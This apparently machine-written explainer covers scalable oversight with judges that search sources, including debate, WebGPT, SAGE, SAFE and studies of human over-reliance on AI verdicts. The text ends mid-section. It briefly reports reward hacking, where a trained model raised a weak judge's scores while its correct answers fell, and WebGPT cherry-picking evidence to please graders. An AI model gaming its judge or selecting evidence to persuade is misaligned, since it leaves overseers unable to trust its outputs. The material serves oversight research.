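# Retrieval-augmented evaluators for scalable oversight of AI outputs

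## What a judge with access to sources is, and why overseers want one

A retrieval-augmented evaluator is a language model, or a person working with one, that looks up passages in outside sources before judging another AI system's output. The model or person that gives the verdict or score is called the judge. Developers need very large numbers of these judgements, both to train models by rewarding outputs the judge scores highly and to test finished models before release. Work on these evaluators is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker judge can supervise a system whose work it could not reliably check unaided.

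Oversight becomes difficult when the judge knows less than the system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes three levels of difficulty. At the first, a person can demonstrate the task, such as labelling an image. At the second, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise when it is done well, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot, so human approval still works as a training signal. At the third, an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, even with the explanation available. Approval then stops tracking correctness, and training widens the gap by rewarding the model for whatever the judge approves.

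In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a smaller, fixed model as its only judge. The judge's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. The researchers could see the decline only because they had kept the correct answers aside for measurement. A developer without those answers would have seen only the rising scores.

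### A wrong answer about a theme song

In *SAGE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025) describe a model that was asked who sings the theme song of *Half & Half*, an American sitcom that ran on UPN from 2002 to 2006. The model answered Erica Campbell. Closed-book judges, which use no outside sources, accepted the answer. The paper's own system, also called SAGE, searched the web, found sources that named Melonie Daniels, and rejected the answer. In *I've always wondered who*, TV Guide answers a reader who asked the same question. It also names Daniels, a gospel artist who, according to the magazine, co-wrote the song.

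SAGE is a judge with search, which means it receives passages from outside sources before it decides. The limited set of passages that such a judge reads is called its evidence packet. Judges with and without search differ less than their names suggest, because SAGE's instructions let it use its own knowledge when the evidence is inconclusive.

Ignorance only partly explains why a closed-book judge would accept Erica Campbell. Badshah and colleagues found that judges without search tend to confirm whatever answer they read, and that a model may do so even when it gives the correct answer if asked the question directly. When GPT-3.5 marked its own answers to a set of ambiguous questions, it passed 81% of them, whereas GPT-4 passed 67% of the same answers when marking against a prepared key. Badshah and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that closed-book judges endorse facts that have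 gone out of date since their training, overrate long answers, change their verdicts after small changes in the prompt, and invent supporting evidence. The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024. A current model would presumably recognise more of the answers, but it would still not know what changed after its training ended.

Reference answers, which someone writes in advance and graders treat as correct, would have settled the theme song question without any search. A grader only has to compare an output with them. But writing them takes work, and people then have to keep them current. For example, one of the SAGE test questions asks where a certain conference takes place "this year". Simple matching also marks correct answers wrong when they use different words. And on the tasks that most concern overseers, such as open-ended research or summarizing a very long document, there may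 be nobody who can write the reference answers.

### Debate, and the text the judge cannot see

Irving and colleagues proposed debate to help a judge in that position. Two AI debaters argue for opposing answers, and a judge chooses between them. In the 2018 version, both debaters see the question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

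Their example is choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of objection down to a statement simple enough for the judge to assess, without listing every beach and temperature.

Complexity theory makes the idea more precise. Let *H* be a judge that answers yes or no and can run only fast (polynomial-time) checks.

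- Alone, the judge computes *H*(*q*) for a question *q*, and can settle only questions that are easy to answer.
- With one adviser, who supplies a supporting statement *x*, the judge says yes if some *x* exists for which *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. This covers the class NP, the questions whose answers are easy to check once somebody has found them.
- With an opponent, who replies with *y*, the yes stands only if there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every possible *y*. Alice has to find a statement that survives all of Bob's objections.

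Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The paper presents this only as an analogy, since it assumes perfect debaters and a human judge is much less reliable than *H*.

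Sources matter at the end of the argument, where the judge has to assess the last statement. In the holiday example, somebody must know or find out whether the passport office is that quick. Irving and colleagues foresaw questions too large to show a judge, such as an enormous photograph or the whole internet. They suggested that debaters reveal small parts, for instance a piece of a webpage, provided that what they reveal cannot itself be a lie. Pixels easily meet this condition, but a webpage might not. In the paper's one experiment, debaters revealed pixels from an image of a handwritten digit to a classifier that worked from a handful of pixels. With six pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

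Later experiments used text instead of pixels. In the design Bowman describes in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the debaters have a story that takes tens of minutes to read, and the judge sees only the short excerpts they select. This information asymmetry stands in for the gap between a capable system and its overseer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains why experimenters create the gap by hiding a text. This leaves the judge's reasoning intact, whereas a weak model used as the judge may follow the arguments so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise. But the design is less realistic, because future systems will probably surpass their overseers in reasoning as well as in what they have read, and a hidden story models only the second advantage.

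The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had their consultant argue for the correct answer and the incorrect one equally often. This imitates a bad case of training on human approval, where the human cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. They concede that this baseline is easy to beat, because half the time the judge's only adviser is arguing for the wrong answer.

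### Answers that bring their own references

The other, more practical origin is *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained GPT-3 to search the web through Bing, open pages, quote extracts and write an answer from them. Human graders then compared pairs of answers, each with its references attached. The reasoning was that graders struggle to establish whether an arbitrary technical claim is true, but can judge fairly easily whether a given passage supports it. Graders also agree with one another more often on that narrower question. They preferred the best model's answers to those of people using the same browser in 56% of comparisons.

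Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that training encourages the model to cherry-pick evidence, because it chooses its own references and is rewarded when graders find them convincing. They suggested debate as a possible remedy, with models trained to find evidence both for and against a claim. They also worried that citations make an answer look authoritative and so invite over-reliance, where people follow an assistant into errors they would not have made alone.

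Automated checkers now do much of what WebGPT's graders did with references. Badshah and colleagues name two predecessors of their own system: FActScore (2023), which splits a long text into single facts and checks each against Wikipedia, and SAFE (2024), which runs a Google search for each fact. SAGE searches several times for one answer and revises its query as it goes. Debate experiments have moved from pixels to stories, then to mathematics, coding and science questions, and debate is now also used in training. When Kenton and colleagues repeated their 2026 mathematics experiment with a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The results seem to depend heavily on who the judge is, though. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found gains for human judges and mixed results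 for weaker models.

### Three uses of retrieval

Retrieval means fetching relevant passages from a document collection or the web. These procedures can use it at different stages, as the theme song example shows.

**To score an output.** The judge looks up the song and marks "Erica Campbell" wrong. There are no debaters. SAGE works like this.

**Retrieval can guide debaters.** They receive passages about the show before they argue, or they fetch their own. Guidance is the term for any retrieved material or directions that debaters or judges receive before the verdict. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), a system for verifying factual claims, one debater draws on a fixed collection of documents and the other on live web search. Each revises its answer after reading the other's, and a judge decides only if they fail to agree. This is a looser kind of debate than the 2018 proposal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges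 Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes debate before a judge, which is a method of oversight, from discussion among several models followed by a vote, which aims at better answers. One risk of guidance is that a passage naming Daniels may reveal to every reader which side is supposed to win.

One reason overseers want a judge with access to sources is to check what debaters say. If a debater claims that the credits list Campbell, the judge, or a tool acting for the judge, can look at the credits. Kenton and colleagues used a very simple version in 2024, a program that checked whether a quoted passage appeared in the hidden article. Such a check catches invented quotations but not genuine ones that misrepresent the rest of the text.

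The term "retrieval-augmented" describes both judges that retrieve and retrieval-using systems that are being judged. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) describes a system with one component of each kind. One uses retrieved arguments to reply to a simulated user in a debate, and the other scores such replies between 0 and 1. WebGPT was a system under judgement, and its graders read the material it had selected for them. The two kinds differ in their incentives, because training rewards the system under judgement for finding passages that make its answer look good, while a judge that runs its own searches gains nothing from either verdict.

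### What a source can do to a judgement

Giving a judge access to sources can have three quite different effects. The source may correct the judge, as it did with Melonie Daniels.

Retrieved sources may also mislead a judge. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues present this as a case of the model relying on an unreliable source. A judge who trusted the same page would have accepted the answer. Sources also contain smaller errors. A ranking of sitcom theme songs by Okayplayer credits the *Half & Half* theme to "Melanie Daniels". Most people would take that for a misspelling, but a program that compares names letter by letter would treat it as a different singer. SAGE has no explicit measure of a source's credibility, so its design does not direct the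 judge to discount several pages that repeat the same mistake.

Access to the source may also make debate unnecessary. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, debate helped judges who could not see the article, but it did no better than giving the judge the article without a debate. Likewise, a judge who has the TV Guide reply does not need two AI systems to argue about Erica Campbell. If a developer only wants the right verdict, it makes sense to look the answer up. But giving the judge the source ruins a researcher's test of whether debate helps a weak judge, because the judge's accuracy then reflects the source and is little evidence of the debate's effect.

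Most of the evidence on judges with search comes from factual questions whose answers appear on a page somewhere. The harder cases look more like the graduate-level science questions that Bowman proposed as a better test of debate. The question writers confirmed that scientists from other fields found them difficult even with Google and tens of minutes, partly because the answers depend on working knowledge that people in the field seldom write down. GPT-4 with search got 39% of them right at the time.

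## Turning an answer into searches and a set of passages

A judge with search may need only one query to check who sang a theme song, but a page-long biography of the singer may contain dozens of facts, and the judge needs a procedure for working through them. A full procedure splits the answer into claims, writes a search query for each claim, retrieves candidate passages, selects the few that the judge will read, assesses whether they suffice, searches again if they do not, and then gives a verdict. Few systems do all of this. Some judge the whole answer at once, and others search a fixed number of times regardless of what they find.

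### Splitting an answer into claims

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the standard way to split an answer, in which a language model turns each sentence into separate claims that can be checked against evidence. Each claim gets its own search and label, and the labels together give a score for the whole answer. For example, "Daniels, a gospel artist, co-wrote the theme and sang it" becomes three claims, one about her profession, one about co-writing the theme and one about singing it. Each claim has to name Daniels, and the last two also have to name the show, because a search engine cannot identify who "she" is or which theme "it" refers to.

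Language models split answers into claims quite reliably. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims by hand against the 15 answers they came from. One claim misstated its source, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

Deciding how finely to split an answer is harder. An answer with one mistake scores 75% if the model splits it into four claims and 90% if it splits it into ten. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the same text can therefore get different scores from different splitters, which makes published scores hard to compare. *CREDENCE* (2026) also cites evidence that breaking a text into very small pieces can make fact-checking worse.

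### Finding passages

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The usual formula, BM25, counts how often those words occur and corrects for the length of the passage. Keyword search finds exact names well but misses passages that make the same point in other words. Embedding search handles paraphrase better. A model converts the query and each passage into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and the search returns the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. But it may rank a passage on the same subject above one that contains the exact name.

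Many systems run both searches and merge the results. They cannot simply add the two scores because, as *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) explains, keyword and embedding scores have different ranges and distributions. Reciprocal-rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each passage's position in the two lists:

score = 1/(60 + keyword rank) + 1/(60 + embedding rank)

The 60 is a conventional constant that keeps first place from counting for too much. A passage that one of the searches did not find gets nothing for that search. Suppose the two searches return these ranks for the *Half & Half* question:

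| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Guide's reply naming Daniels | 2 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.0323 |
| A cooking page about half-and-half cream | 1 | 4 | 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.0320 |
| A list of the show's episodes | 3 | 3 | 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317 |
| An interview about singing over a sitcom's opening credits | not found | 1 | 1/61 = 0.0164 |

The TV Guide reply has the highest combined score, although it tops neither list. The interview has the lowest, although it tops the embedding list. If each search returned 40 passages, a passage ranked fortieth in both would score 0.0200, still more than the interview, so the method strongly favours passages that both searches find.

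*An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (2022) found that this kind of fusion beat either search alone on most datasets. A weighted sum of adjusted scores could do better still, but only with the right weight, and a developer needs example questions to find it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, chose fusion by rank because a judge needs the right passage to be somewhere in its evidence packet and does not much care whether it comes first. (They count ranks from zero, which changes the scores slightly.)

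### Selecting passages and deciding whether to search again

In Pavlíček and colleagues' system, a second model then reads the claim alongside each candidate passage and reranks the candidates. The best go into the evidence packet, which holds at most eight passages and 16,000 characters.

A judge can confirm some claims only by combining several passages. Pavlíček and colleagues use the example "The founder of Acme was born in France". The judge needs one passage saying that Mira founded Acme, another that she was born in Alder, and a third that Alder is a city in France. The third shares almost no words with the claim, so a single search may well miss it.

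Pavlíček and colleagues compare several ways to proceed from there. In the simplest, a model reads the packet, decides whether it has enough information and, if not, names the missing fact, here the country that Alder is in. Another method writes up to three questions before searching. A third works through the questions in order. It asks who founded Acme, checks the answer "Mira" against a quotation from the source, and only then asks where Mira was born. In a fourth, an agent chooses its own searches and which passages to read.

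Searching again can lose evidence as well as add it. These procedures reselect the packet whenever new passages arrive, so the passage about Alder might displace the one about Mira's birth. Even when nothing is lost, more searching may not improve the verdict.

### SAGE step by step

SAGE skips the splitting step and judges a short answer as a whole. Badshah and colleagues demonstrate it on the question "When was the last perfect game thrown in baseball?" A perfect game is one in which no opposing batter reaches base. The answer being judged was Félix Hernández's game of August 15, 2012.

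SAGE first wrote the query "last perfect game in MLB history". A web search returns up to three results for each query, each with a title, a short extract and an address. The model then summarised the results, which showed that Domingo Germán had pitched a perfect game on June 28, 2023. In the reflection step, the model compares the summary with the answer and notes what is still missing, and here it noted that the answer was out of date. SAGE stores the query, summary and reflection in a running memory, which it uses to write the next query, in this case "perfect game baseball MLB after 2012". After three rounds, the judge reads the question, the answer and the memory, and returns "true" or "false" with an explanation. The process takes ten model calls, three in each round and one for the verdict.

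The model writes its first query from the question alone so that the search does not start by assuming the answer is correct. A query built from the answer, such as "Félix Hernández perfect game 2012", would have brought up pages confirming that Hernández pitched a perfect game on that date, which he did, and a careless judge could have taken them as support for the answer. But this protects only the first round. By the second, the model has already compared the evidence with the answer in its reflection, which is presumably how "2012" got into the second query.

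SAGE allows its judge to fall back on its own knowledge. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) prompts its judge to use only the supplied material and to ignore any instructions inside the passages, which is a sensible precaution because anyone can write a web page. Its judge can also answer "not enough information", while SAGE's must choose between true and false.

### How well SAGE agrees with people

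Badshah and colleagues took 300 questions from each of five public datasets: AmbigQA (ambiguous questions), HotpotQA (questions that require several sources), NQ-Open (real Google queries), TriviaQA (trivia) and FreshQA (questions about recent events). GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini were both the models under test and the judges. The paper's tables shorten GPT-4o-mini to "GPT-4o", which is the name of a larger model. All three are well behind current models, so the absolute levels of agreement are dated.

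Three graduate researchers marked the 1,800 answers to AmbigQA and HotpotQA against the reference answers. GPT-4 marked the answers to the other three datasets, also against reference answers.

The main measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Two markers who both accept most answers will often agree even if neither looks at the evidence. Kappa is (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₒ is the share of cases on which the markers agree and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If people accept half the answers, chance agreement is 50% however many the judge accepts. A kappa of 0.38 then means agreement on 69% of answers, and 0.70 means agreement on 85%.

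Those are the HotpotQA results for GPT-4o-mini judging its own answers, first without search and then with SAGE. The same model's results with other set-ups show where the improvement came from:

| Judge | AmbigQA (kappa) | HotpotQA (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| No search, majority of ten verdicts | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| No search, majority of three different models | 0.61 | 0.53 |
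| One search, then a verdict | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| SAGE, one round | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| SAGE, three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

On HotpotQA, a single plain search produced well over half of the gain. On AmbigQA, summarising, reflecting and searching again added nearly as much as the first search. A fourth round lowered agreement, which Badshah and colleagues attribute to redundant and irrelevant evidence.

The search engine also mattered. With Tavily instead of Serper, three rounds reached only 0.70 on AmbigQA, less than one round with Serper. Search helped little when the judge could already answer the questions. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on its own answers matched GPT-4's marks 86% of the time with or without SAGE. On FreshQA, where it judged GPT-3.5's answers, SAGE raised agreement from 70% to 91%.

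### Where SAGE went wrong

Badshah and colleagues also read through 100 cases in which SAGE disagreed with the human majority.

| Cause | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 32 | The evidence was accurate, but the judge misread it or reasoned badly |
| Contextual misunderstanding | 23 | SAGE misunderstood the question and wrote poor queries |
| Incomplete evidence | 15 | The search found too little |
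| Hallucination | 13 | The evidence was unclear, and the judge fell back on its own knowledge and invented reasons |
| Conflicting evidence | 7 | Sources disagreed, and the judge gave too much weight to earlier ones or weighed them badly |

These add up to 90, and the paper does not account for the other ten. Misunderstood questions and insufficient evidence account for 38 cases, so better searching could have fixed well under half of the errors. Even among these failures, only 21 of the 299 queries that the researchers graded were completely off-topic.

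The categories are rough, though. One question was when the Royal Liverpool Hospital opened before its redevelopment, and the answer under test was 2022, the year the new building opened. SAGE found the correct year, 1978, and noted the mismatch in its reflection, but still accepted 2022 in its verdict. The paper classifies this as contextual misunderstanding, although the search succeeded and the final judgement failed. The example of hallucination looks mislabelled, because SAGE correctly rejected the claim that Sarah Michelle Gellar was the *Roseanne* star in *Scream 2*. The *Roseanne* star was Laurie Metcalf.

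In another case, SAGE's verdict may have been better supported than the human markers'. Asked who first communicated by wireless telegraphy, a model answered Guglielmo Marconi, and the markers accepted it. SAGE found an 1895 demonstration by Jagadish Chandra Bose and rejected the answer. The markers used the reference answers as their main benchmark, so kappa partly measures agreement with those answers, including any that are debatable.

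### SAFE and its successors

The best-known method for long answers is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), SAFE splits the answer into facts and rewrites each one to stand alone. It then checks whether the fact is relevant, writes a search query, runs it on Google and labels the fact supported, unsupported or irrelevant.

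This takes a lot of searching. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) ran SAFE with GPT-4o-mini on 559 claims. At the prices the paper gives, SAFE made about five searches and cost about 0.6 cents per claim, mostly for the searches. Each claim took about 27 seconds, roughly what SAGE needs for a whole answer. At these rates, an answer with 200 facts would cost more than a dollar and need about a thousand searches.

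SAFE's negative labels seem less reliable than its positive ones. On one of the question sets that Xie and colleagues used, SAFE with GPT-4o was correct on 92% of the claims it labeled true and 66% of those it labeled false. This gap is partly because only a quarter of the claims were false, and another set with more false claims showed no such gap. But SAFE may also label a claim unsupported simply because its search did not find the right page. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search to save money. Its counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93 with the original SAFE's, compared with 0.82 for unsupported claims.

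In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that SAFE treats every claim as if a source could prove or disprove it. Much ordinary writing consists of advice, opinion and hypothetical examples, so their method, VeriScore, extracts only the verifiable claims. They also found that SAFE's relevance check threw out many claims it should have kept.

But if a method ignores relevance, a model can raise its score with true statements that nobody asked for. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore to compare several training methods. When they removed irrelevant claims, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers.

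VeriScore's labels also often differ from human ones. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), annotators checked claims about scientific and scholarly concepts and agreed with VeriScore 69% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.27. These figures may overstate the agreement, because the annotators worked mainly from VeriScore's search results.

Other successors try to save time or find better evidence. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extracts claims from larger chunks of text, skips the search when the model is already confident, and collects whole web pages because search snippets often omit the evidence needed to judge a claim. *VeriFastScore* (2025) runs a search for each sentence, then uses one trained model to split the answer into claims and label them all in a single call. None of these methods is clearly the best. *Can We Trust the Judges?*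 (2026) concludes from the literature that no measure of factuality has yet proved robust, general and efficient to run.

### Choosing a design

Whether to split an answer into claims depends largely on how much of the answer matters. Badshah and colleagues describe a model that correctly answered that the tennis player Sherwood Stewart was born before Javier Frana, but gave Stewart's birth year as 1957 instead of 1946. SAGE detected the error but reasonably passed the answer, since the question was only who was born first. A claim-by-claim check would have marked the year wrong, which is what a developer would want for a biography.

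Splitting also loses some of the protection SAGE gets from its first query. VeriScore uses each claim it tests as the search query. Some older systems turn the claim into questions first, which seems worth the extra step when a claim could be true but out of date.

The judge can read either summaries or the original passages. SAGE's judge reads summaries, so it has less to read but can't see what a summary left out or got wrong. Pavlíček and colleagues' judge reads only source passages. The SAGE results don't show which is better. Agreement rose when the researchers added summaries and reflection to a single search, but they added both at once and credit the reflection.

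A fixed number of searches makes costs predictable but wastes money on easy claims. There is little evidence that an adaptive number improves accuracy. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested a system that could ask for a second search when it was unsure. Accuracy rose from 38.1% to 47.6% on 63 claims from the AVeriTeC benchmark, a gain of six claims, and fell from 60.0% to 56.4% on 55 climate claims, a loss of two. Supplying the correct evidence directly raised accuracy to 87.3% and 70.9%, so both ways of searching fell well short of finding the evidence the judge needed.

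Finally, a developer has to choose between the open web and a fixed collection such as a copy of Wikipedia. The web is more current and covers more subjects, but its results change from day to day and between search engines. A fixed collection lets researchers repeat a test exactly and check whether it contained the right passage. It also makes it easier to exclude pages that reveal the answer. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study of one web-based dataset in which, for most of the false claims, the evidence included material leaked from an existing fact-check. A judge that finds such material can copy the fact-checker's verdict, and its score is then a poor measure of how it would handle a claim that nobody has checked.

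## Choosing what the judge sees: sources, reasoning or a verdict

People can copy an AI assistant's verdict, just as a judge with search can copy a published fact-check. An assistant that has researched a claim can offer search results, quotations, an argument and a conclusion, and the developer has to decide how much of this the judge sees.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this choice at Google DeepMind. One of their examples concerns whether strawberries provide a significant part of the vitamin C that a person needs each day. From least to most leading, an assistant can show:

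- its search results, meaning the queries and the pages they returned, each with a short extract
- selected quotations, such as a health site's statement that adults need 40 mg a day
- its reasoning, here that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg, more than a day's requirement
- its verdict, "accurate"
- its confidence in the verdict, "high (95%)"

Each addition saves the judge work but makes it easier to skip checking. In the strawberry example, another quotation gives the vitamin C content as 5 to 50 mg per 100 g, but the assistant's reasoning about the daily requirement uses only the higher figure of 58.8 mg. Only a judge who reads the quotations can notice the conflict. The assistant picks the quotations, so they aren't neutral, but they leave the conclusion to the judge.

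### Dividing the work between an AI judge and people

Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the reference answer.

The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence on both sides, copied out the most relevant quotations, reasoned from them, and rated each claim and then the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, leaving an average of about 33. The majority rating became the verdict, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the confidence score. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs rated a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with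 a confidence of 0.61.

The AI judge matched the reference answers on 87.7% of sentences. Crowdworkers who did their own online research matched 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But the AI judge did much worse on sentences where its own outputs disagreed, so Jain and colleagues accepted its verdict only when its confidence was above 0.62 and gave the other 280 sentences to people. On those 280, the AI judge was right 60.5% of the time, and the human majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Dividing the work this way raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

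The gain is small because people handled only 15% of the sentences. The AI judge was right on about 92% of the rest, so overall accuracy could not have exceeded roughly 93.5% even if people had made no mistakes. The researchers also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. But a range of other thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the AI judge alone.

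### What helped people with the hardest sentences

Jain and colleagues next asked whether the AI judge could help people with the 280 sentences it was unsure about. This is a demanding test because the judge is less accurate on these sentences than the people it is helping.

Ten separate groups of about 72 people took part. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different display. One display had only search results, and another added quotations. Six combined reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores in different ways. The last had two full write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The displays carried warnings that the material could mislead.

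These are the individual accuracies that the paper gives for the main displays:

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
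| Two opposed write-ups | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% does not appear in the paper, but it follows from the other figures in that row. Accuracy without help is 69.3% in the caption of the paper's main chart but 67.3% in its appendix. Only the lower figure fits the results for right and wrong verdicts, so quotations seem to have added six percentage points, not four.

People clearly relied too much on the AI's reasoning and verdicts. Compared with people who had no help, those who saw this material did far worse when the AI's verdict was wrong and much better when it was right. The two effects nearly cancelled out. Adding a confidence score did not solve the problem, even though the scores were fairly accurate and all 280 were low.

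A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance. Jain and colleagues found no statistically significant over-reliance when people saw the verdict alone or reasoning without a verdict. But the largest estimated loss among those displays was almost as large as the loss from a verdict with a confidence score, and it narrowly missed significance, so these results do not show that a verdict alone is safe.

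Quotations were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without measurably reducing it when the AI was wrong. But the evidence for them is fairly weak. The overall improvement had a p-value of 0.023, which would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. Only about 110 of the 280 sentences had a wrong verdict, so the experiment could have missed a modest drop in accuracy in those cases.

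Jain and colleagues also repeated three of the conditions with a bonus for people who reached 80% accuracy. With the bonus, people given quotations were not significantly more accurate than people working without help (72.4% against 68.9%). People still relied too much on reasoning and verdicts.

The two opposed write-ups seem to have had little influence in either direction. Jain and colleagues point out that they had not trained the model to argue both sides. They also point out that this display had twice as much text as the next longest, so people may have stopped reading.

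### A wrong verdict can rest on good evidence

Jain and colleagues classified each case by whether the AI's verdict was right, which they acknowledge is a crude measure. Suppose the assistant finds that strawberries contain 58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g and that adults need 40 mg a day, but misreads one number and rejects the claim. Its verdict is wrong, but a person who sees only the quotations has the information needed to correct it.

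The quotations may have done no harm when the AI's verdict was wrong because they were mostly sound, even though the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The lack of harm is therefore little evidence that people can resist misleading quotations. To test that, researchers would have to grade the quotations separately from the verdict and look at cases where the quotations were misleading.

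### Practice removed the benefit

The ten groups produced too few ratings per sentence for majority voting, so Jain and colleagues ran another round with search results and quotations, open to all previous participants. On the 280 sentences, participants were right 75.1% of the time individually and 84.5% by majority vote. Combining the majority votes with the AI judge's verdicts on the other sentences gave the study's best overall accuracy, 91.3%.

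Much of the apparent gain from quotations may have come from practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The people behind the earlier figure of 89.3% had no quotations, but they also had less practice. In a later wave, unassisted people from the same pool reached 74.1% individually on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Dividing the work between them and the AI judge gave 90.3%, and adding quotations gave 90.5%, effectively no difference.

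The most leading display, with quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, now lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. That was still well above the AI judge's 60.5%, so people were not simply copying its verdicts. Jain and colleagues compared successive waves of participants rather than following the same people, so some of the improvement may reflect who chose to come back. Either way, a developer who gives people an assistant should keep testing whether they do better with it than without it.

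### When explanations are worth showing

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in an earlier paper, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims that other people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. Half the claims were true. Some crowdworkers saw ten retrieved passages, and others saw a short explanation by GPT-3.5 that included its verdict.

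Overall accuracy was 59% with no help, 73% with passages and 74% with explanations. Explanations were also much faster, at one minute per claim compared with two and a half for passages. The averages hide a large difference between claims that GPT-3.5 got right and claims it got wrong:

| What people saw | GPT-3.5's explanation right | GPT-3.5's explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
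| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Giving people the passages along with an explanation did not reliably protect them when the explanation was wrong, even though they spent as long on each claim as people who had only the passages.

The table suggests a rough rule for choosing between explanations and passages. If *a* is the share of claims that the AI gets right, people should score about 0.87*a* + 0.35(1 − *a*) with explanations and 0.79*a* + 0.54(1 − *a*) with passages. These scores are equal when *a* is about 0.70, so explanations should help more above that point and passages below it. The same calculation for the DeepMind study, comparing quotations alone with quotations plus reasoning and verdicts, gives a break-even point of about 0.74.

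GPT-3.5's explanations were right on 78% of the claims, which may explain why explanations and passages performed about equally well. The DeepMind assistant was right on only 60.5% of the sentences that people had to judge, and quotations did better there. These estimates come from small samples, and people might trust an assistant differently if its accuracy changed. But they suggest a problem with showing people an AI judge's explanations when the judge keeps the cases it is confident about, because people then receive the cases where its reasoning is least reliable.

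Showing people explanations for both sides reduced their over-reliance on GPT-3.5, but it also lost much of the benefit of explanations when GPT-3.5 was right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. GPT-3.5's explanation for the claim repeated that he ranked third, while its explanation against the claim correctly gave his rank as fifth. Participants had no sources to check either statement, and neither explanation responded to the other, as it would in a full debate. Participants most often said they chose the side that seemed more convincing.

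When people spotted a wrong explanation, it was often because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false a claim about where the judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave details that confirmed the claim. Newer models presumably contradict themselves less often, so people would have one fewer clue that an explanation is wrong.

### Judges who know the system is usually right

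In these experiments, the assistant found the evidence and people could read it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied people who saw an AI's answer and then had to find the evidence themselves.

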